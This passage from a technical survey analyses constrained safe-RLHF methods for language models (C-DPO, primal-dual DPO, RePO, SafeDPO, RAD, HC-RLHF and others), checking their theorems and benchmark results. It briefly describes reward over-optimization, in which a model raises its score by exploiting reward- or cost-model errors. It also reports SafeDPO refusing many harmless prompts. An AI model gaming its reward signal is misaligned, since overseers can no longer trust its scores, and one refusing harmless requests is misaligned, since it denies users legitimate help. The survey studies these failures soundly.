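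| C-DPO, multiplier 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF, first round) | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |

C-DPO with a multiplier of 0.4 is the best of these models by CMDP standards, since it has the highest reward of any under the limit, but it is a poor example of a safe model. If its costs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 16.70, about 49 percent of its responses would have a cost above zero, which the cost model classifies as harmful. The real distribution surely has another shape, but with an average this close to the limit and a spread this wide, a large share of harmful responses is hard to avoid. The abstract nevertheless describes the result as a safety guarantee that ordinary DPO lacks.

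Beaver-v1's figures suggest that Safe RLHF's training stopped short of its optimum. Its cost limit was also 0, but its average cost was $-11.64$ and its reward was the lowest in the table, so the policy seems to have been far inside the limit when training ended. A method that had converged would have let cost rise toward the limit to earn more reward, or lowered its multiplier until the limit no longer affected training. This is only a hint, because the test prompts differ from the training mix and Beaver-v1 started from a different model.

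### A proof for primal-dual DPO

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, set out to prove convergence for a method that never trains a separate reward or cost model. They first train one model, $\pi_r$, with ordinary DPO on helpfulness comparisons. Dividing its formula by the formula for the constrained policy leaves

$$c(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_\lambda(y|x)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x.$$

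The cost of a response equals, up to an additive constant, how much less likely the response is under the constrained model than under the model trained only for helpfulness. Du and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model for human judgements of harm and train $\pi_\lambda$ directly on those judgements. Their method uses two language models instead of Safe RLHF's language model, reward model and cost model, which saves memory.

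The full algorithm then adjusts the multiplier over $K$ rounds. In each round it trains $\pi_\lambda$ for the current multiplier, samples $N$ responses, and collects $M$ human judgements of whether each response is safe. The share of "unsafe" votes gives an estimate of the cost because, under the assumed model of human judgement, a response with cost $c$ is voted unsafe with probability $\sigma(c)$.

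The theorem assumes that some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit, that the designer knows an upper bound $\rho$ on the optimal multiplier, that rewards and costs are bounded and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. With high probability, the shortfall in reward and the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit are then both at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt K}+\text{error from estimating costs}+\text{error from limited preference data}.$$

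Both errors can in principle be made arbitrarily small, but making the first term ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds, each with its own training run. The output is also a random draw from the $K$ trained models, so the bound applies to the mixture, not to the last model trained.

The last term matters most for language models, and it is enormous. The proof treats every combination of prompt and response as a separate entry in a table, and the error grows with the square root of the number of entries. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in the original LLaMA models, the number of possible 512-token responses to a single prompt has over 2,300 digits. Each combination also needs enough comparisons in the data, but Huang and colleagues' training set has only about 27,000 comparisons in all. The term also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible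 cost and is about 22,000 if that cost is 10. For any real language model, the bound therefore does not rule out any cost. It shows what would be true with unlimited data and identifies data coverage as the weak point.

Du and colleagues prove a second theorem for a version that collects new comparisons as it trains. This version gives the model a bonus for responses that the data cover poorly, so the result no longer depends on what the original dataset contained. The bound still depends on the number of entries in the table, and the amount of new data has to grow larger than that number.

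They did not run either algorithm as analysed, because asking people for new judgements during training is expensive. Even a small run would be expensive, because each response would need many judgements. A response with a cost of $-5$ gets an "unsafe" vote only about once in 150 judgements, so a handful of annotators would nearly always all vote "safe", and the formula that converts votes into a cost would return minus infinity. They ran two other versions instead. One uses a fixed multiplier of 1, 2, 3 or 4 and has no rounds. The other starts from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and updates the multiplier using one of the Peking group's cost models, although the method was meant to work without a cost model.

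Both versions started from the same 7B model that Huang and colleagues used in their tests. On the Peking group's test prompts, scored by that group's reward and cost models, multipliers of 2 to 4 did better than most published alternatives. The adaptive version clearly improved on those results with less than an hour of extra training. Beaver-v3, the last of the Safe RLHF models, scored higher still, but Du and colleagues point out that it needs more memory and has no theoretical guarantee. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, both versions beat every competitor, including Beaver-v3. Du and colleagues leave extending the theory to neural networks, where the problem may no longer be convex, for future work.

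### Proving something about the final model

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, prove convergence for the final model that training produces. Their method is "optimistic", meaning that it first predicts the next policy and multiplier from the previous round's information, then uses those predictions to compute the actual update. This damps the cycling that occurs when the policy and the multiplier keep adjusting to each other's changes.

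The version that they ran on a language model is simpler. If $g_t$ is the amount by which cost exceeds the limit in round $t$, the logarithm of the multiplier moves in proportion to

$$2g_t-g_{t-1}=g_t+(g_t-g_{t-1}).$$

The ordinary update uses $g_t$ alone. The extra term raises the multiplier early when cost is rising and lowers it early when cost is falling. Over all rounds, the updates sum to the running total of overshoots plus the current overshoot. This is the proportional-integral controller that Stooke and colleagues had used on Safety Gym, with equal weights on the two terms and applied to the logarithm of the multiplier.

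The main theorem assumes that some policy meets every limit by a fixed margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every possible response a probability of at least $p_{\min}>0$. The KL divergence between the optimal policy and the current one, plus the squared error in the multiplier, is then at most a constant times $\rho^{t-1}$, for some $\rho$ below 1. (This $\rho$ is different from Du and colleagues' bound on the multiplier.) This is much faster than a $1/\sqrt K$ rate. The bound shrinks tenfold about every 22 rounds if $\rho$ is 0.9, and about every 2,300 rounds if it is 0.999. The theorem covers the last iterate, but it requires solving for the exact best policy over all possible responses at every step.

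A corollary covers policies with parameters, such as neural networks. It adds assumptions about how smoothly the policy depends on its weights and how far each computed update may be from the exact one, and its bound no longer shrinks to zero. The remaining error is a per-round term multiplied by up to $2/(1-\rho)$, so a $\rho$ close to 1 both slows convergence and allows a larger remaining error. At $\rho=0.999$, the multiplier can reach 2,000. The per-round term also depends on $p_{\min}$, which for 512-token responses can't exceed one divided by a 2,300-digit number.

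Li and colleagues say that large enough batches of samples can make the error of each update arbitrarily small, and that the remaining gap shrinks as this error does. I read that claim narrowly.

A gradient step on the parameters provably matches an ideal step over policies when the policy is a table with one parameter per response. In a neural network, larger batches don't reduce the difference between the two steps.

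Their small example has one prompt and two responses. The constraint caps the probability of the higher-reward response at 0.3, which is also its probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.05. With step sizes of 0.6, the optimistic method converges to the optimum and the plain method never does. A linear approximation around the optimum shows that plain simultaneous updates spiral outwards when both step sizes are above about 0.24 and inwards when they are below it. The KL penalty damps the updates somewhat, and the optimistic term adds enough damping to tolerate larger steps.

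In the language-model experiment, Li and colleagues similarly chose a large step size for the multiplier to make the plain method unstable. They set it to 0.5, where Dai and colleagues had used 0.01 to 0.04, and trained the reproduction of Alpaca-7B with the Peking group's first reward and cost models. The optimistic version met the limit with competitive reward, while the plain version ended less safe. This result is useful for anyone who doesn't have the resources to tune step sizes, but it doesn't show that Safe RLHF was unstable at its own settings. The policy update was ordinary PPO, which the theorems don't cover, and only the multiplier's update was optimistic.

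### What "certifiable" certifies

Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty with weight $\lambda$ on cost above the limit. They prove that if every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum.

According to the proof, a policy that exceeds the limit by more than $\epsilon$ scores below $R_{\max}-R_{\max}=0$, while the constrained optimum incurs no penalty and so scores at least 0. The second claim fails if rewards can be negative. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.15, another has a reward of $-1$ and a cost of 0, and the limit is 0. For $\epsilon=0.1$, the theorem requires a weight of 10. Always giving the first response then scores $1-1.5=-0.5$, which is higher than the safe response's $-1$, even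 though it exceeds the limit by 0.15. Doubling the required weight to $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$ fixes the proof.

Strong duality implies that the best policy doesn't exceed the limit at all once the fixed weight is larger than the optimal Lagrange multiplier, as with the walking robots' penalty in the one-state example. But it is hard to know how large that multiplier is.

Pandit and colleagues' cost model outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1, and they count a response as safe below 0.5. With a weight of 30, all test responses were safe, but many were much less helpful. If rewards range from $-10$ to 10, the repaired theorem allows the average cost to exceed its limit by $20/30$, about 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost could then be anything up to its maximum of 1. Under these assumptions, the theorem therefore guarantees no safety even at a weight that is already too high for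 helpfulness. The theorem also requires an exact optimum and no KL penalty, and PPO on a 7B network guarantees neither condition.

They separated the effect of the penalty from that of their new cost model by training all four combinations. People then judged the models' responses to prompts from the group's own evaluation set.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
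| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the objective raised safety by 6 percentage points, and changing only the cost model raised it by 11. Changing both raised it by nearly 30, which one would not expect from the theorem or the separate effects. One possible reason is that the fixed penalty switches off below the limit, so it depends heavily on the cost model scoring harmless responses below that limit.

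Another of their tests bears on why the original cost model did so badly for them. On 1,000 examples from the Peking group's own test data, the model flagged all 534 unsafe responses as unsafe, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. It therefore agreed with about 58 percent of the labels, whereas Dai and colleagues had reported between 84 and 96 percent. Unfamiliar data can hardly explain the gap this time, so a more likely explanation is that the two groups scored responses differently.

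Pandit and colleagues also prove a guarantee for single responses. The model writes several candidates, and the program picks the one with the highest reward after the weighted penalty. If at least one candidate is under the limit and the weight is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. Discarding every candidate over the limit would achieve this without any weight. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of their model's chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF's model. The guarantee applies to the cost model's score, so a harmful response that the cost model scores as harmless can still be chosen.

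### Putting the limit on the reward

The reward model has the same weakness as the cost model. Huang and colleagues note that optimizing a learned reward alone often makes responses worse, a problem called over-optimization, because the learned reward is an inaccurate measure of what people want. Early in training, a higher score means a better response, but past some point the language model raises its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

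In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used constraints to counter overoptimization. They studied systems that add up several reward models, each for a different aspect of quality, and looked for the score beyond which each one stops being a useful guide. These thresholds shifted with the correlation between the reward models, so measuring each model separately is not enough. They then limited each reward model's score at its threshold during training, and report that this improved performance on their evaluation.

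If a reward $r$ has an upper threshold $\theta$, the combined objective contains $r-\lambda(r-\theta)$, which equals $(1-\lambda)\,r$ plus a constant. The multiplier $\lambda$ therefore lowers the weight on a reward model that has exceeded its threshold, and can make the weight negative. Designers no longer have to choose the weights by hand, but they have to find the thresholds, which requires a measure of quality independent of the reward models.

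The same remedy could apply to a learned cost. Training a language model under a strict cost limit favors responses that the cost model wrongly scores as very safe, and an average cost far below the limit may be a sign of this. Huang and colleagues' theorem on model errors does not cover this problem because it measures the errors on the reference model's responses. In Du and colleagues' bound, the problem appears as the coverage term, which no dataset of practical size can make small.

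## Limits on single responses, bad tails and confidence levels

A language model can meet a limit on average cost even if one response in ten is harmful, because very safe responses offset the harmful ones. The usual reason for accepting this, given by Du and colleagues, is that a limit on every possible response is hard to enforce with a neural network. Since 2024, several groups have tried stronger limits. Some limit each response, some limit the worst part of the cost distribution, and some release a model only after it passes a statistical test. All of these methods still depend on a learned cost or on safety labels.

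### A penalty that safe answers can't offset

The simplest repair is to set every negative cost to zero before averaging. RePO (rectified policy optimization), the method of *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, does this. With $\{C\}^+=\max\{0,C\}$, it solves

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y,x)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\{C(y,x)\}^+\bigr].$$

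In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 responses have a cost of $+10$ and the average cost is $-3.5$, but the average rectified cost is 1. Pandit and colleagues' fixed penalty also ignores cost below the limit, but it applies to the average cost, so it would be zero here.

The paper proves that this problem has the same solution as one that requires $C\le0$ for every response. If a policy has any chance of giving a response with positive cost, its average rectified cost is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes its objective arbitrarily bad.

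No finite $\lambda$ is enough to enforce this strict limit exactly. A rectified cost can't fall below zero, so no policy can have an expected cost strictly below a limit of zero, and Slater's condition fails. In the previous section's example of a dangerous question, the reference model gives a full answer (reward 3, cost 2) 80 percent of the time and refuses (reward 1, cost $-2$) the rest of the time. With $\beta=1$, the best policy under the rectified penalty gives the full answer 35 percent of the time at $\lambda=2$, 1 percent at $\lambda=4$ and 0.02 percent at $\lambda=6$, but the share never reaches zero.

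RePO therefore treats $\lambda$ as a penalty that can only rise:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\min\bigl\{\lambda_k+\alpha\,\overline{\{C\}^+},\;\lambda_{\max}\bigr\}.$$

The bar denotes an average over the batch. The ceiling keeps training manageable, but once $\lambda$ reaches it, RePO applies a fixed penalty to harmful responses. The theorem assumes $\lambda$ has no upper limit, so it doesn't cover this case.

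The rectification can be applied to advantages or to the costs of whole responses. PPO trains on advantages, and even a harmful response can have a negative cost advantage if it is less harmful than usual. RePO instead splits each batch by the cost model's score for the whole response. It trains responses with a cost of at most zero on reward alone, and the others on $(\text{reward} - \lambda \cdot \text{cost})/(1+\lambda)$. Making a safe response even safer earns nothing, which removes the incentive to build up a surplus of safety on easy prompts.

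In one RePO experiment, the starting model's average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the ordinary constraint did not make the model safer because the constraint was already satisfied, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

The main comparison used two starting models. SACPO, one of the baselines, is a variant of DPO that trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other.

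| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
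| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

When Safe RLHF was applied to Llama, safe responses offset harmful ones, so the average cost was far below zero even though the cost model scored 23 percent of responses as harmful. RePO did better on every safety measure, and its reward ended slightly above the starting model's.

The paper treats the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectification alone. That is plausible for Llama, because the researchers trained all the models themselves. For Alpaca, they used Safe RLHF and SACPO models released by other groups, so the training data and settings may also differ. RePO also ended with a lower average cost than the other methods, so part of its advantage comes from a safer model overall rather than a better distribution of the same total cost.

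The last two columns differ considerably. RePO trained against the same cost model that scored the responses, and GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts that shared only 100 with the first. Either difference could explain the drop from 96 percent to 72 percent. The ranking also changed. With Alpaca, the cost model rates Safe RLHF as safer than SACPO, while GPT-4 rates it as less safe.

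### SafeDPO

RePO approaches its target only as $\lambda$ grows without limit. The target itself has a formula. The best policy takes the reference model, removes every unsafe response and reweights the rest by reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} & \text{if } c(x,y)\le0,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the dangerous question, this policy always refuses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, derive a training method from the formula that needs no reward model, cost model or multiplier. (They worked at LG AI Research and are not the group that trained the walking robots.)

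They assume that on every prompt the reference model gives a safe response with probability at least $\delta$, and they call this mild because a model can always refuse. With bounded rewards, they also prove a version with a finite penalty $K$ on every unsafe response. The optimal policy's chance of an unsafe answer is at most $\epsilon$ on every prompt if

$$K\ge (r_{\max}-r_{\min})+\beta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

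In the example, rewards span 2, $\delta$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 1, so a penalty of about 8 limits unsafe answers to 1 percent. If the reference model refused only once in a million tries, the penalty would need to be about 20. The guarantee holds for each prompt separately, which a limit on the average over prompts can't ensure. However, it requires the exact optimum, and the program doesn't use a finite penalty.

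SafeDPO instead edits the preference data. Each example contains two responses, a label for the more helpful one and a safe-or-unsafe label for each.

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places, so the safe one becomes the preferred response.
- If both are unsafe, SafeDPO drops the pair.

Ordinary DPO then runs on the edited data. A response with a reward of minus infinity would lose every comparison with a safe one, and the swaps produce those results. Kim and colleagues prove that the edited data give the same objective as the ideal preferences, which cannot be observed.

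The safety margin, $\Delta$, strengthens the training signal from pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The loss for such a pair is $-\ln\sigma(g-\Delta)$, where $g$ is the log-probability gap that DPO increases, and the training signal is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta-g)$. At $g=3$, the signal is 5 percent of its maximum without a margin, but still above 99 percent with $\Delta=10$. *BSO* (2026) calls the margin a heuristic that does not come from the objective, while Kim and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the optimum. Both can be right, because the ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe response is infinite, and subtracting a finite margin leaves it infinite. A real network never reaches an infinite gap, so the margin matters in practice. SafeDPO produced a high share of safe responses even at $\Delta=0$, and helpfulness suffered at $\Delta=50$.

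The experiments used about 27,000 of the Peking group's comparisons for training and 3,000 for testing. A control experiment dropped every pair whose preferred response was unsafe, without swapping any. The resulting model gave a much smaller share of safe responses, so filtering alone does not explain SafeDPO's results. The Peking group's cost model classified between 95.5 and 97.9 percent of responses as safe for SafeDPO models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

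The measured safety of the 7B SafeDPO model depends on the judge. The cost model rated about 97 percent of its responses safe, and GPT-4 rated all of them safe, where safe meant a score above 5 out of 10. People who labelled 200 responses gave it an average safety score of 0.943, compared with 0.932 for Safe RLHF, a difference of about two responses. They scored both models about 0.5 for helpfulness, and scored the model before safety training 0.868. GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all the models, but Kim and colleagues suspect that judges like GPT-4 favour safe answers when asked about helpfulness.

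The cost of strictness appeared on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The judge here was GPT-5.1.

| Method | Refuses harmless prompts | Safe on unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness only | 0% | 14.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused about four times as many harmless prompts as Safe RLHF. A 100 percent safety score also doesn't prove that a model is always safe. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 200 prompts, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate on similar prompts is below about 1.5 percent.

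SafeDPO's formula gives unsafe responses a probability of exactly zero, which a language model's output layer can't do. The formula also defines safety by the annotators' labels, and the network has to generalize from those labels to unlabelled responses.

### Comparing whole cost distributions

A limit on every response may be too strict for a general assistant, while a limit on the average does not account for rare disasters. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose an intermediate approach called RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance), which compares the new model's entire cost distribution with that of the reference model.

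The condition is first-order stochastic dominance. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of a model's responses stay at or below, and let $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ be the same quantity for the reference model. If $Q_\pi(q)\le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$, the new model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost threshold. Lower costs on typical responses therefore can't make up for higher costs in the tail. However, the condition only limits cost relative to the reference model. In the experiments, the reference model gave safe responses only 55 percent of the time, and a model with the same cost distribution would satisfy the condition.

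Two distributions often can't be ranked this way, so RAD adds up the gaps where the new model is better and requires the total to reach a target $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^1\bigl(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\bigr)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

This quantity does not certify dominance by itself, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the reference model's costs are 5 for nine responses in ten and 10 for the tenth, and the new model's costs are $-10$ and 20 in the same proportions. The gap in the first nine-tenths contributes $0.9\times15=13.5$, which meets the researchers' target of 10 even though the cost of the worst tenth has doubled.

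They do prove a weaker result. Weight the quantiles by a function $w(q)$, and call the weighted average cost $\rho_w$. Uniform weights give the ordinary mean, and weights only on the top quantiles give the average cost of the worst responses, known as CVaR (conditional value at risk). If the weighted gaps reach $\kappa$, then

$$\rho_w(C_\pi)\le\rho_w(C_{\text{ref}})-\kappa+V,$$

where $V$ adds up the weighted gaps at the quantiles where the new model is worse. In the example with uniform weights, $V=0.1\times10=1$, so the mean must fall by at least 9. (It falls by 12.5.) With weight only on the worst tenth, the new model has no favourable gap at all and misses the target. The paper says that $V$ typically approaches zero as training converges, but the reported dominance scores give only the difference between the favourable and unfavourable gaps, so a reader can't check this from them.

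To train on this constraint, RAD samples responses from both models, scores them with the cost model and sorts the scores into quantiles. The sum of gaps between the two models' quantiles equals the minimum transport cost of moving one distribution onto the other. A smoothed version of this optimal transport problem has usable gradients, which determine how much safety credit each response earns. RAD raises and lowers the constraint's Lagrange multiplier as in Safe RLHF.

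Without the smoothing, lowering a quantile that is already better than the reference increases the formula's sum, but lowering one that is worse changes nothing until it crosses the reference. The direct incentive is therefore weakest where the new model has become worse, and weighting the tail doesn't remove this flat region.

Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with seven weightings, three times each. They set Safe RLHF's limit to an average cost of $-10$ to make the two constraints comparable. GPT-4o mini then compared answers to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in any of the training.

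| Weighting | Safe, by the cost model | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (average limit) | 93% | | |
| Uniform | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| One quantile (VaR) | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst share (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
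| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The paper says that RAD consistently produces more safe responses than the baselines, but two of the seven versions produced fewer than Safe RLHF. Uniform weighting, which treats all quantiles alike, did no better than a limit on the average on either test. Weightings that emphasize the tail smoothly gave the clearest gains, which were modest. For some weightings, the HarmBench figures also varied by up to 13 points between training runs. As expected, CVaR had a better tail than Safe RLHF and a slightly worse average. Its reward was also more often lower.

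### Testing before release

The limits so far apply to quantities estimated during training, and those estimates can be wrong by chance. HC-RLHF, the method of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore adds a test. It trains separate reward and cost models, as Safe RLHF does, and produces a candidate language model. It then tests the candidate on data held out from training, and only a candidate that passes goes into use.

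This follows the Seldonian framework, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019 for machine learning in general. A Seldonian algorithm divides its data in two. One part selects a candidate, and the other part serves only for the safety test. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no solution. The guarantee has the form

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{the algorithm returns a policy with }\mathbb{E}[C]>d\bigr)\le\delta.$$

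A Seldonian guarantee does not ensure that an algorithm is useful, because an algorithm that always returned no solution would satisfy it. The guarantee also requires testing a candidate on data that was not used to choose it, because a candidate chosen for scoring well on some prompts will look safer on those prompts than it is.

Here is how such a test can work, with invented numbers. The limit on average cost is 0 and the permitted error rate $\delta$ is 5 percent. The tester draws 1,000 held-out prompts and takes one response to each. The measured costs average $-1.0$ with a standard deviation of 16, roughly the spread in one of the constrained-DPO results above. A standard upper bound, based on Student's t distribution, is

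$$\bar C+t_{0.95}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}=-1.0+1.65\times\frac{16}{\sqrt{1000}}\approx-0.17.$$

This is below 0, so the candidate passes. A candidate with an average of $-0.5$ would get a bound of about 0.33 and fail, although its true average may well be under the limit. Certifying it would take about 2,800 responses.

The t bound assumes that the sample average is approximately normally distributed. A tester who doesn't trust this assumption can use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range. If costs always lie between $-30$ and 30, the first candidate's bound becomes 1.32 and it fails too, though it would pass with the same average over about 5,400 responses. Hoeffding's inequality assumes less than the t bound, but it needs more data and rejects more models.

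If the first candidate passes, the tester has good evidence that its average cost is below zero, but nearly half of its responses could still count as harmful, as with that constrained-DPO model. Chittepu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on HC-RLHF, describe its constraint as a high-confidence limit on expected cost. Such a limit lets safe responses offset harmful ones. A Seldonian test could instead limit the share of harmful responses. If 8 of 1,000 tested responses were harmful, the 95 percent upper bound on the true share would be about 1.4 percent.

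Repeated testing also raises the chance of approving an unsafe candidate. If a team tests 20 unsafe candidates, each on fresh data and each with a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Teams that retrain and retest after every failure therefore need a stricter threshold for each test.

The HC-RLHF paper reports that its models satisfy the constraint with high probability and beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, according to learned models and GPT. The confidence level accounts only for sampling error, not for prompts from another source or harm that the cost model misses. A response that the model gives once in 5,000 tries is also absent from about 82 percent of samples of 1,000 responses.

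### Limits applied while the model writes

A developer who can't retrain a model, or who wants to change the limit later, can enforce it when the model answers. One approach puts the remaining cost budget in the state, as *Saute RL* did for simulated robots and *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) does for language models. If the budget starts at $z_0=d$, then

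$$z_{t+1}=z_t-c_t,$$

and any step that makes $z$ negative gets a very low reward. An agent with 100 decisions and an allowance of 25 fast ones then behaves differently after using 24 of them than after using 10. The problem becomes an ordinary MDP, and its optimal policy stays within the budget in every outcome if some policy can.

Tracking the remaining budget is harder for text. In Safe RLHF the cost is zero until the last token, so the budget would remain full until the response was finished, when it is too late to change the response. The method therefore needs a cost for partial responses, which requires another learned prediction. Stopping early helps only if the user hasn't already seen the harmful part.

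*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows how much it matters to predict the final score of an unfinished response when decoding. ARGS and PARGS scored partial responses with models trained on full responses or on labels copied from them, and they did badly on helpfulness. CD-Q, which learned to predict the expected final score, did best of the three.

That paper's own method, LARA, keeps Safe RLHF's limit on average cost but applies the multiplier during decoding instead of training. The developer finds $\lambda$ from scored samples of the frozen model, much as Huang and colleagues do, but never retrains the model. To answer a prompt, Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$.

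For such samplers, the multiplier corresponds to the constrained optimum less closely than the paper says, because the formula reweights all possible responses while Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of a few. For the dangerous question, the right multiplier is 0.847 and the optimal policy gives the full answer half the time. At that multiplier the refusal scores higher, so Best-of-N gives the full answer only if all $N$ draws are full answers. With two draws, this happens 64 percent of the time and the average cost is 0.56, which is over the limit of 0. With eight, it happens 17 percent of the time and the average cost is far under the limit. Whether the limit holds thus depends on $N$ as well as on $\lambda$. In the experiments, however, the calibrated multiplier was at the boundary for 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with smaller values violating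 the limit and larger ones meeting it.

LARA also has a theorem that bounds the error in the multiplier when it is estimated from limited data. One term in the bound grows exponentially with the size of the scores. With rewards and costs between $-1$ and 1, a multiplier of at most 1 and $\beta=1$, reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 240 million sampled responses per prompt. Real scores have a much wider range, so they would require even more. The theorem shows that calibration works in the limit of many samples, but it doesn't give a practical sample size or bound harm.

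### Learned walls inside the network

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) look for safety constraints in the model's internal activations, the numbers that represent the text so far. They start from a result by Lindner and colleagues (2024) that any mixture of policies known to be safe in a CMDP is also safe, because expected cost is linear in how often a policy visits each state. The safe demonstrations therefore span a polytope, a region with flat sides, which gives a learner a cautious estimate of the safe set without seeing the cost function.

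Their method, SaP (safety polytope), learns such a region from text labelled safe or unsafe. A small network turns the activations $h$ into features $f(h)$, and each of $K$ facets sets a limit:

$$\phi_k^\top f(h)\le\xi_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K.$$

SaP checks these limits before the model produces each token. If the activations are outside the region, it looks for the nearest activations inside and lets the model continue from there. The safety filter for machines works the same way, but on motor commands instead of activations.

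Across nine kinds of attack, SaP reduced the average success rate from 12.9 to 0.3 percent for Llama2-7B, from 55.8 to 3.3 percent for Ministral-8B and from 27.6 to 11.8 percent for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, barely changed. SaP was trained on examples from only the three most effective attacks for each model, so the results include attacks it had not seen. Some facets specialized, for example in kidnapping or bullying, although the training labels didn't mention categories.

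An ordinary neural classifier distinguished safe from unsafe text more accurately than SaP (97 against 91 percent for Llama2), but steering with it gave a weaker defence. Accuracy on labelled text is evidently a poor guide to how well a classifier's boundary will work for steering activations.

The CMDP result doesn't give SaP a guarantee. The result concerns averages over a policy's whole behaviour and starts from policies known to be safe, whereas SaP limits the activations at a single token and fits a classifier to labelled examples. The steering also solves its problem only approximately, in a few steps. A robot's filter can rely on a known worst case for the brakes, but nobody has a bound on how often text from inside the polytope is harmful. Chen and colleagues say that the method lacks a rigorous theory and that attacks can make the steered output incoherent, especially with Ministral-8B.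 Incoherent answers count as failed attacks, so they may account for part of the improvement.

### Harm that the cost signal misses

Suppose one of these methods worked perfectly and no response ever had a positive learned cost. The chance of harm would still satisfy only

$$\Pr(\text{harm})\le\Pr(C>0)+\Pr(\text{harm and }C\le0).$$

Training can drive the first term to zero, but it can increase the second, which contains the harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe. Suppose the reference model gives 80 safe answers in 100 to some prompt, and the cost model misses one of the 20 harmful ones. If training removed the other 19 and changed nothing else, about 1.2 percent of answers would be harmful. But training also raises the probability of helpful answers. If the missed answer has a reward 2 points higher than the safe ones, its share rises to 8.5 percent with $\beta=1$ and to 41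 percent with $\beta=0.5$. In all of these cases, every answer meets the per-response limit according to the cost model.

Researchers can measure this gap for robots. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns costs from preferences for simulated robots and compares the resulting agents with a PPO-Lagrangian agent trained on the true costs. Language models have no true cost to train on, and the closest substitute is human judgement. The annotators for Safe RLHF agreed on which of two responses was safer only about two-thirds of the time.

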